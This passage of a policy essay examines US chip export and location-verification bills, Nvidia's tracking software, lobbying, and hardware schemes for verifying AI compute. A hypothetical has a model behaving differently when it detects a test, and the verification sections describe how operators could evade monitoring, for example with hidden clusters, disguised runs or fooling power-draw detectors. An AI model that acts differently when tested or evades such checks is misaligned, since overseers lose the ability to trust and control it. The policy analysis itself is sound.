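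Better location checks would improve these estimates as well as enforcement. Nobody can yet say whether the known cases are most of the problem or a small part of it.

### Did the industry think it could be done?

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible." But Foster, who co-sponsored the bill and once designed chips as a particle physicist, had already told Reuters in May 2025 that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips contained much of it. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

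In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately responded during technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. He added that they never put anything in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor responded to requests for comment.

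Foster's account is second-hand, and he wants the bill to pass, but earlier evidence supports it. In December 2025, three months before the association's statement, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software. An Nvidia official said the software estimated a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, which is the principle behind a ping check.

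The association could fairly say that nobody had tested such a system across many countries and against determined smugglers. It also represents companies whose chips may lack the security features that Nvidia's have. But its description of the system as "potentially infeasible" is harder to defend, because its best-known member had already built a version.

An opponent of the bill argues more broadly in Tech Policy Press that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale and would require vast infrastructure and close international cooperation. But the Act does not require real-time tracking, and an occasional ping would satisfy it.

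### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia turned its software into a product called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA (2026) presented it in May as a way for data centres to monitor large numbers of GPUs and run them more efficiently. Customers install a program on their servers that sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On Blackwell and newer chips, it can also use cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

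Nvidia's monitoring software was optional for customers at first. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that this made it a poor tool against smuggling, since smugglers could decline to use it. Nvidia later began requiring it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips. Even then, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

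On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified at a public Senate hearing, Nvidia announced a much wider requirement. All "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that Nvidia could verify the identity and location of their hardware during BIS inspections. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery.

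Nvidia said that the software already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world's AI computing power equaled about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even if each monitored GPU counted as two and a half H100s, the software would cover only about 1% of that total.

The requirement applies to neoclouds, so a foreign company that buys chips for its own use may fall outside it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties, and TecnoAndroid found neither a deadline nor an explanation of how Nvidia would verify locations during inspections. The software could meet CSET's criteria if it uses signal timing, as the official described in 2025, but it is closer to the inventory software that the CSET researchers rejected if it mainly relies on what the customer's server reports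 about itself.

The announcement still weakens the argument that tracking is impossible, because Nvidia now requires it of some customers even though no law does. A law could add to Nvidia's policy, because the company can change its terms at any time and its rules do not bind other chipmakers.

### Backdoors and remote shutdown

A backdoor is a hidden way into a computer system. An American agency or a criminal might be able to use one in a chip to read the owner's data or switch the chip off. Nvidia campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes in its defence of the bill. Fear of backdoors has also affected sales. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans access to Chinese systems. Nvidia denied that they could.

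A ping check needs neither feature. The chip only has to sign a random number and return it, without reading the owner's files or obeying outside commands. Brass and Aarne described the method as a way for owners to prove roughly where their chips are without giving anyone the power to monitor them at will. Fleet Intelligence has similar limits. Jacobs reported that it cannot disable a GPU or change how the GPU behaves, and that customers can examine its code.

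Monitoring software can still create ordinary security problems, as happened with another Nvidia tool in 2026. Lava found the GPUs behind Chinese internet addresses because their operators had left the tool open to the internet, where anyone could read each chip's model and identification number. Lava also found that outsiders could crash the tool, a flaw Nvidia then fixed. Neither problem was a backdoor, and a ping check can be much simpler than a full monitoring program. But both problems support the critics who want independent experts to test any location software before Commerce requires it on every exported chip.

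Critics can also point to supporters who want to go further. Brass and Aarne discussed "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location could not be verified. Foster said in November that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. The location checks in the Chip Security Act would work without such a licence.

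## Why did the export bills get further than domestic oversight?

Most of the chip bills continue a China policy older than the 2023 safety proposals. Safety researchers and advocacy groups supported that policy and helped develop location verification, but their ideas for domestic oversight stayed in separate bills. Existing export powers and distrust of China kept the chip bills alive after early defeats, while a dispute over state laws divided supporters of domestic rules. The White House's position and the design of the bills better explain why the chip bills advanced in 2026 after a similar one had failed in 2025.

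### Did the safety proposals turn into export bills?

The best evidence that they did comes from Foster, who was considering operating licences for GPUs long before he announced his bill for 2027. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Foster (2025) described a "long game" that began with chip tracking. Later, each chip would also need a licence to start up, which its owner might have to renew every six months.

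Foster expected that the owners of large clusters would eventually have to report how they used them, and renewal would let officials insist on it. His example of an owner who might refuse was an American, Elon Musk. He also wanted to split the key for issuing licences among the countries that control the chip supply chain. If six countries each held a part and any four could issue a licence, no president could decide alone. International AI safety conferences would then have something concrete to negotiate, namely the conditions for running GPUs.

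This closely resembles the renewable permission and shared control that Sastry and colleagues described. But Foster's partners had other reasons for joining him. Foster said his colleagues on the House China committee had mostly built their careers on being tough on China, and that he and Cotton "agree on approximately nothing".

The public case for the Chip Security Act was also about China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that the bill was meant to stop controlled chips from reaching China. Before the committee vote in March 2026, FDD Action, a group that favours a hard line on China, sent members *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026). It cited news reports on smuggling and a former official's estimate that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen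 times as powerful by 2027. It did not mention compute thresholds or the possibility that people could lose control of AI.

The order of events also suggests that export policy was not a disguise for safety rules. Phenomenal World (2025) places the chip controls of October 2022 within a wider turn towards economic rivalry with China, which included subsidies for American chip factories that August. Several members who started with chip controls later proposed domestic safety rules openly, which would be odd if they had been using export policy to disguise such rules. Lieu and the New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer co-sponsored the Chip Security Act more than a year before Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that in September 2026 Gottheimer and Lawler, the author of the Remote Access Security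 Act, announced a bill on controlling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision.

So an older China policy advanced, with some help from safety researchers. Foster is an exception, but the parts of his plan that went beyond tracking never became binding requirements in the bill.

### Existing powers and the defence bill

An export bill gives new instructions to an agency that already has a statute to enforce, licensing staff and criminal penalties for violations. S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act would each need a new regulator. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the government cannot build a regulator's expertise in a few months.

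The chip bills also had a simpler path through the House. The chairman of the committee that handles export controls wrote the OVERWATCH Act, while Obernolte and Trahan's original draft could have gone to eight committees. The chip bills could then be attached to the annual defence bill. *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes a technology lobbyist calling the defence bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025".

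Even the Trump administration turned to export law when it became worried about a model made in the United States, because no domestic law had given officials a more suitable power. On 12 June 2026, Bullock writes, it used export controls to forbid Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime and thinks its legal basis may be questionable.

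This is good evidence that existing powers shape what the government does. But BIS had the same powers in 2025, and the same committees handled exports. The defence bill the House passed that September still left out the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act (Akin, *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions*, 2025).

Even the President's support doesn't guarantee a measure a place in the defence bill. In 2025 Trump wanted the bill to include a measure overriding state AI laws, but negotiators dropped that too. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said the measure needed "a separate coalition", according to PYMNTS.

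### How far did the parties agree on China?

Foster said that winning agreement on the need to detect smuggling had been "like pushing on an open door". The lopsided votes for the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act support his claim. Even opponents of tracking often agree that smuggling should be detected. The Dataquest article *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should drop the tracking requirement and give BIS more money and staff to catch people who evade the controls.

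Domestic bills, including Hawley and Blumenthal's, also have sponsors from both parties, so a lack of bipartisan sponsors did not hold them back. Rivalry with China helps these bills less than it helps export controls because opponents of domestic oversight can cite it too. After two strong open models came out of China in 2026, the Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* said the models should jolt the United States out of its "fashionable AI fears". For a member of Congress who thinks mainly about the race with China, limits on Chinese buyers protect the American lead, while duties on American developers might reduce it.

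The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes this combination of supporting AI growth at home and restricting chip exports. It notes that OpenAI and similar companies were lobbying for much the same approach in 2024.

People who agree that China is a rival can still disagree about which chips to sell there. In September 2025 David Sacks said that China was quickly reducing its dependence on American chips, and that the United States might lose to Huawei unless its companies could sell more widely. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reported that he was then asking Republican senators to drop the act. The act's supporters also wanted to beat China. The parties' agreement about China therefore explains the votes against smuggling better than it explains the bills to restrict sales that the President had approved or might approve.

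### What DeepSeek changed

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with leading American systems. R1 made a new federal threshold harder to defend, but it cannot have caused the end of the existing one, because Trump revoked Biden's order on the same day.

DeepSeek built R1 on its earlier V3 model, whose technical report gives enough information to estimate the computation used in training. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights to process each token, or small piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token.

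- The main training run took about 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 operations.
- That is one-thirtieth of the American threshold of 10^26.
- A cluster of 1,000 example chips, running at 40% of full speed, could do it in about 95 days.

The estimate leaves out DeepSeek's experiments and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, so the total was higher, but it would have to be many times higher to reach 10^26. Hooker had warned that capable models could fall far below a fixed threshold, and R1 was a famous example. An American reporting rule would not have applied to DeepSeek at any threshold, which also helped those who argued that domestic rules would burden only American companies.

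DeepSeek had the opposite effect on chip enforcement. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the company had used Nvidia chips that American rules barred from sale to China, and Reuters wrote in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) that smuggling had "taken on new urgency" as a result. *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (Reynolds, 2025) also linked Foster's proposal to the smuggling reports that followed DeepSeek's success. The Chip Security Act came less than four months after R1. In March 2026 FDD Action was still using DeepSeek as an example, citing a report that it had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells.

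Members could also have drawn the opposite lesson about exports. If a Chinese company could do so much with so little computing power, keeping chips from it might achieve less than Congress hoped. The reports of prohibited chips let supporters of the controls blame poor enforcement rather than the controls themselves. Supporters could also argue that a developer who gets more out of each chip gains more from every smuggled one. These arguments are reasonable, but members who already wanted stricter enforcement had little reason to look hard for weaknesses in them.

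### Who would pay?

The chip bills put most of their costs on companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines, and some of Nvidia's customers stood to gain. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act because it would have put their orders ahead of Chinese ones, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, a field that might gain business from the rules, backed the Chip Security Act, NBC News reported. They argued that better checks would make American chipmakers more competitive.

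Domestic oversight would cost different companies than the export bills would. Developers would pay for audits and safety reports, and cloud companies would have to run the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed. Microsoft and Amazon's support for GAIN AI is therefore little evidence of whether they would support such a rule.

In late 2025 none of the leading AI developers had made a formal public statement on the GAIN AI Act, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*, although Anthropic's Amodei openly supported export controls. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested that developers feared Nvidia: "They can move you to the back of the line." Anthropic may have had less to fear because it also uses chips from Amazon and Google.

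Some AI developers supported regulation, so industry opposition does not fully explain why Congress avoided domestic rules. Altman asked Congress to introduce licences in 2023, and Anthropic helped defeat a 2025 attempt to ban state AI regulation, Quartz reported. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nvidia's Huang, however, lobbied against both chip limits and state AI rules, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. A company can also support regulation in general and still fight the details of a particular bill.

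Lobbying filings show that these companies now spend more in Washington. The figures below come from CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*, Kwon's *엔비디아, 역대급 로비에도…美 의회 대중 칩 규제 못 막을 듯* (a Korean report on data from the watchdog OpenSecrets), and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
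|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2022 | $90,000 | CBS News |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Nearly $5 million | CBS News |
| Nvidia | January to September 2026 | $4.69 million | Kwon |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 2025 | $1.8 million | CBS News |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $2.1 million | UA.News |
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $1.5 million | UA.News |
| Amazon | 2026, as reported in November | $14.5 million | Kwon |
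| Alphabet (Google) | 2026, as reported in November | $14.3 million | Kwon |
| Meta | 2026, as reported in November | $19 million | Kwon |

These totals do not show how much a company spent on any one bill or which side it took, and Meta and Amazon lobby on many subjects unrelated to AI. The totals also vary by source. UA.News puts the combined spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at nearly $6 million for the third quarter of 2026, whereas POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* gives about $7.5 million, perhaps because the two sources count outside lobbying firms differently.

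Nvidia's lobbying spending does not predict what happened to the bills. The company spent nearly $5 million in 2025 and got the GAIN AI Act removed. It was on course to spend more in 2026, but three chip bills advanced anyway. By then, Nvidia's opponents on the bills were also spending more. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. In the third quarter, Anthropic listed the OVERWATCH Act's export controls among the subjects it lobbied on.

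Campaign donations don't explain the difference any better. Between 2016 and 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association's political committee gave more to the campaigns of Michael McCaul, who wrote the ENFORCE Act, than to those of any other politician, but the total was only $11,000.

The costs of the bills explain who fought over them better than they explain who won. Nvidia thought it might sell up to $50 billion of AI chips a year in China, according to *Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China*. Few companies had more to lose from a bill or more money to spend opposing it.

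### Licensing, open models and state laws

Licensing frontier models met resistance soon after the 2023 hearings. Marcus and Anderljung had both warned that licences could protect large companies from competition, and opponents made that their main objection. Requiring a licence before release also threatened open models, because developers cannot take back copies of a model's weights once they have published them. The chip bills do not restrict what American developers publish, and even the AI diffusion rule had exempted published weights.

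Some critics disliked the people behind the proposals as much as the rules. The magazine *Reason* attacked California's SB 1047 for making developers "prove a negative to a hostile regulator" and predicted that "AI doomers" influenced by effective altruism would run it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, and some of its members work on preventing AI disasters. Obernolte said that his colleagues had become "much more realistic" about AI and that its dangers did not include "an army of evil robots", according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. But he later wrote the FRONTIER Act, which covers models that evade human control.

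White House opposition strengthened this resistance. In February 2026, officials tried to stop a fairly modest transparency bill from a Republican legislator in Utah, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. In September, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and Speaker Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

But the administration's position had become less consistent by then. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Bullock reports that the White House responded with a voluntary programme to test such models before release, and that senior officials considered compulsory licences like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Domestic bills still did not advance, which suggests White House opposition was not the only obstacle.

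Another obstacle was that Republicans wanted a ban on many state rules in exchange for federal ones. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept this trade before Trahan agreed. Bullock, who works on serious AI risks, considered their June draft the best federal framework yet, but he did not want Congress to pass it as written. For three years, it would have overridden every state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He thought most of the AI safety community would support the draft, or at least stop opposing it, if it replaced only the state safety laws that matched its own rules.

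Many of the people most likely to want domestic oversight thus opposed the main bill to create it. The July version seems to take less power from the states, but Trahan was still rewriting that part in November. Export control, by contrast, is already a federal responsibility, so the sponsors of the chip bills could propose stricter rules without asking California or New York to give anything up. I think this dispute would have slowed the FRONTIER Act even under a president who liked it, since Democrats would still have had to decide how much state law to trade away.

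White House opposition is a weaker explanation for the export bills. The administration helped defeat the GAIN AI Act, but the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the OVERWATCH Act almost unanimously despite Sacks's objections.

### A national-security argument, or a hidden agenda?

Safety groups deliberately courted Republicans. In September 2025 Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Oren Cass of the conservative group American Compass asked Congress to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defence bill. They wrote about competition and military technology, and said American firms, universities and start-ups should not have to wait behind foreign buyers for chips (Carson and Cass, 2025, *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*). Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the act to Transformer as "America First, for AI".

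The same fund's endorsement of the Chip Security Act is entirely about smuggling and China and does not mention domestic oversight of AI. It says smuggled chips help the Chinese military simulate missiles and help the state monitor Uyghurs. When the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered critics of the act, it stressed that the bill checks where chips are, not what they compute.

Opponents said these arguments hid another purpose. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* reported that Nvidia called the AI diffusion rule "doomer science fiction" and accused pundits of "feeding fake news to Congress" about chip shortages. In January 2026 a group of conservative accounts on X attacked the OVERWATCH Act within hours of one another. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* found nearly identical wording in several posts, including the claim that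 former Obama and Biden officials were behind the bill. The Daily Caller News Foundation noted that some posts shared the same mistakes. Huizenga said people were being paid to hold these opinions, but the similar wording alone does not show who organised the posts or whether anyone paid for them.

Safety groups faced this suspicion over domestic policy too. Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had accused some advocates of serving themselves or wealthy backers. The groups called the accusations an attempt to intimidate them.

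The charge has some basis in Foster's case, since he sees chip tracking as a step towards broader control of AI. His opponents can fairly argue that location checks would make later controls easier. They have a weaker case for calling his agenda hidden, because he described it in a published talk and had told Reuters about his plan for licences before he introduced the bill. His reasons also don't explain why Cotton or Mast supported chip bills.

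Republican sponsors answered mainly by defending the bills as Trump's own policy. Banks called GAIN AI an "America First amendment". Before the vote on the OVERWATCH Act, Americans for Responsible Innovation told Republicans on the committee in a fact sheet that faster exports to allies would support Trump's AI Action Plan. At the meeting, Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, also said the bill would carry out Trump's plan, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*. The group may have helped members explain their votes, but it is much less clear that it changed how any of them voted.

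A national-security argument was not enough for a domestic bill either. The sponsors of S. 5616 relied on one, and the bill lapsed. Hawley defended his testing bill as a way of "tracking the national security risks", according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). That bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee.

### Why did GAIN AI fail when the 2026 bills advanced?

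The China argument did not save the GAIN AI Act in 2025. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported that White House officials urged Congress to reject it even though its "America first" framing was designed to appeal to Trump. BusinessWorld's *Big Tech always gets its way with this White House* (2025) observed that the threat of Chinese competition had not stopped the industry from getting the measure removed. A year later, supporters made the same argument in three successful efforts to get chip bills into the defence package.

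| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China argument | Yes | Yes |
| Existing export powers | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against it | Sought to remove or change the two chip-sale bills |
| White House | Lobbied against it | Sacks opposed OVERWATCH, but officials helped draft parts of it |
| House support before final talks | Nothing comparable in the House defence bill | Committee approval for all three |
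| Chips or equipment affected | Included older chips that Trump had agreed to sell | Ban on Blackwells and review of H200 licences; location checks; controls on chipmaking machines |

Existing powers, distrust of China and the safety groups' national-security arguments may all have been necessary, but they cannot explain the change on their own because GAIN AI had them too. Nvidia's customers also supported GAIN AI more directly than they are known to have supported any of the later bills.

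The White House's approach changed more. Mast said that the administration had given technical help with the OVERWATCH Act before the committee vote, while Sacks was publicly attacking the bill. By November, the White House had added its own text on rented chips. It may have decided to influence a bill it could not easily defeat, so this help does not prove that it wanted the bill.

The OVERWATCH Act's design made cooperation easier because its ban covers only chips that Trump had already said China should not have. GAIN AI would have applied to the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip whose sale to China Trump had recently allowed. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* argued that the older chips the bill covered posed no threat to national security. Unlike the later bills, GAIN AI also depended on a disputed claim that sales to China left American customers without chips.

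Members of Congress also had more to react to by 2026. Trump approved H200 sales the day after negotiators dropped GAIN AI, which gave members a specific decision to oppose. The Super Micro prosecution followed in March and the licence records in November. A scandal around Huang also made Nvidia easier to criticise that month. Lau and colleagues report that he resigned on 12 November over affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and returned 11 days later after Trump pressed the board. The scandal may have helped the chip bills survive the final negotiations, but it came too late to explain how they got that far.

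According to Eastland, Huang told senators at his hearing on 3 December that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks then reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting GAIN AI, and Huang said he did not know the details of Banks's bill.

I think the White House's cooperation and a bill that mostly fitted Trump's position on Blackwells best explain the change between 2025 and 2026. But this compares only two defence bills, and too much changed between them to measure the effect of any one cause. For example, the sponsors of the three chip bills had seen GAIN AI fail and could avoid some of its problems. The three bills also went through the final talks together, so they count as closer to one success than three, and none had become law by 4 December.

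The comparison is less informative about domestic oversight. Neither S. 2938 nor the FRONTIER Act has had a committee vote, so nobody knows how many members would support them if their leaders allowed one. The bills may have too few votes, or they may be on hold pending a deal on state laws that would win more members' support.

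## What do chip export and location rules do for AI safety?

The chip measures in the defence bill would directly serve one aim of the 2023 proposals, to keep large amounts of compute away from hostile users. Officials would learn almost nothing from them about how American companies train models in the United States. Supporters also expect indirect benefits: a lead over China that would let American developers slow down, and experience that could later help governments check compliance with limits on training. Critics think the controls make a race more likely and cooperation harder.

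| Aim | What researchers proposed in 2023 and 2024 | What the export measures would do |
|---|---|---|
| Know who trains large models | Registration, inspections and identity checks on cloud customers | Identify some foreign buyers and show roughly where their chips are |
| Test models before release | Compulsory tests and, for the riskiest models, licences | Nothing |
| Stop a dangerous training run | Development licences, or chips that need several parties' approval | Nothing at home; abroad, BIS could refuse to license the chips beforehand |
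| Keep compute from hostile users | Cloud companies could refuse high-risk customers | Ban or review chip sales, detect smuggling and restrict chipmaking machines |
| Verify an international agreement | A chip registry, records kept by the chips, and repeat runs of samples | Help to locate exported chips, without showing what they compute |

### A training run in Texas

Suppose an American company owns 30,000 of the example chips in Texas and starts a training run of 10^26 operations, which will take 97 days. After six weeks, its engineers notice that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, but they continue the run.

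No chip crosses a border, so the company needs no export licence and none of the three chip bills would require anything of it. Even if the chips had the ping-check firmware, the check would correctly place them in Texas every day of the run.

Moving the chips to Malaysia would change little. If BIS required a licence for them, it would know who had bought them, and the ping checks would show that they had not gone to China, but officials would still not learn how the model behaves.

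Export law can apply to a finished model, however. In June 2026, the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company also required a licence for foreign users of a second model, Mythos 5, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. Lutnick cited the 2018 Act's power over emerging technologies and a rule on foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it novel to apply these powers to a model, or to mere access to one.

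On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. By 1 July the department had lifted the controls, as Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*.

A similar letter could disrupt the Texas run by keeping foreign engineers away from the model, but American engineers could finish it. Officials would also have to know about the run first. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026), Hoefer warns that one-off orders like this can grow into a framework before anyone has defined it or the public can comment. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his letter, so other developers could not learn from it what to test or fix.

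### Less compute abroad

The case for the controls is strongest on the quantity of compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen over time. Adding Epoch AI's separate estimate for smuggled chips, about 3% of the world total, would raise this to about 8% if the first figure includes none of them. Neither figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

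Chinese developers seem to be short of chips. According to a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an investor meeting in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and received 16,000. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* also reports that DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and had gone back to Nvidia's.

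Companies short of chips can still train large models. By August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. If an H200 performs like the example chip, either company could use them to complete 10^26 operations in about 289 days.

Research on better AI methods needs much less computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued improvements in AI methods and estimated that a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. On that evidence, export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. Someone who wants to misuse AI can also download an open model, which requires no training compute.

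Chip export controls probably reduce how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve. Nobody has measured whether the controls have reduced misuse.

### Could American developers use the lead to slow down?

Fear of China is a common reason for not slowing AI development. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he wondered whether China would pause too (quoted in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). Export controls could partly address this concern. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart suggest that strong chip controls, together with very strong security for model weights, might preserve the American lead. The federal government could then control frontier AI through domestic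 rules, at least for a while, without an agreement with China.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by about three to four years through 2030. The gap between Chinese and American models could be much smaller, because Chinese developers can rent better chips and copy published methods. The White House has also accused them of training cheaper models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*.

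None of the export bills requires a developer to use the lead for safety work, so a company could spend the time training larger models instead. The argument is more convincing for a package like Sanders and Casar's, which would combine export controls with a domestic pause, than for the chip bills alone.

### From where a chip is to what it computes

Some of the researchers behind location checks also hope to verify what chips compute. Onni Aarne, who co-wrote the ping-check proposal, also co-wrote *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes putting an AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. This processor could count operations or block work beyond an agreed limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls these devices "conceptual".

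A ping check shows only roughly where a chip is. To establish that a country is not training a forbidden model, inspectors would have to go through several more steps:

1. They would have to find the other chips. *How to Catch a GPU* cites data that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s by its cooling equipment, but if a government hides the site, inspectors cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. The 30,000-chip cluster in the example falls within that range.
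2. They would need evidence of what each chip is doing. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, a visual inspection would not be enough. They would need measurements from inside the chip or from its power supply and network cables.
3. Both sides would have to trust the evidence. The operator must not be able to forge it, and the inspectors must not be able to steal trade secrets through it.
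4. Inspectors would compare the evidence with the work the operator had declared, for example by running samples of it again, as Shavit proposed.
5. They would then decide whether the declared work was allowed. If the limit was on total operations, they would have to add up the work at different sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips might share one large run.

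A developer could also use secret and monitored chips together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes one that does forbidden research on a small hidden cluster, then does the main training run on its large, monitored cluster, disguising the run as permitted work.

Researchers have begun to test parts of the second step. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a probe to record the current drawn by one H200 chip during permitted work. A detection program trained only on those recordings then caught nearly all the hidden training of a small language model. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. An operator who secretly trained a model during the first recording could also make the program treat training as normal.

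For the third step, Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would store a hash of everything that passed through, so an inspector could later demand the original data for checking in a secure facility. Light splitters would let each side watch the signals without trusting the other's processors.

The inspector would need to check only a random sample of records. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record. The device, which nobody has built yet, would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre over the cables, but would not directly stop the work.

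In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most were the least mature. One design for counting operations would add 10,000 security blocks to each chip. They would take up less than 1% of the space on an H100, but counters of this kind had no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the technology to spread. If chip companies started in January 2027, it would be in wide use some time between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

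Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one form of hardware guarantee, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then add to existing chips. They also argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology if governments agree to them.

The Chip Security Act could contribute modestly to this work. Better protection for the chips' secret keys would help both ping checks and many of the methods for verifying computation. BIS would gain practice in following up on missing chips. Export controls also concentrate compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement.

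But if Commerce accepts audits and company attestations under the June draft, chipmakers may not have to develop anything new. The Act also leaves out data centres in the United States, which China would want an agreement to cover. A system whose keys and servers are under American control might satisfy BIS but not a Chinese inspector.

### Do the controls push China to build its own chips?

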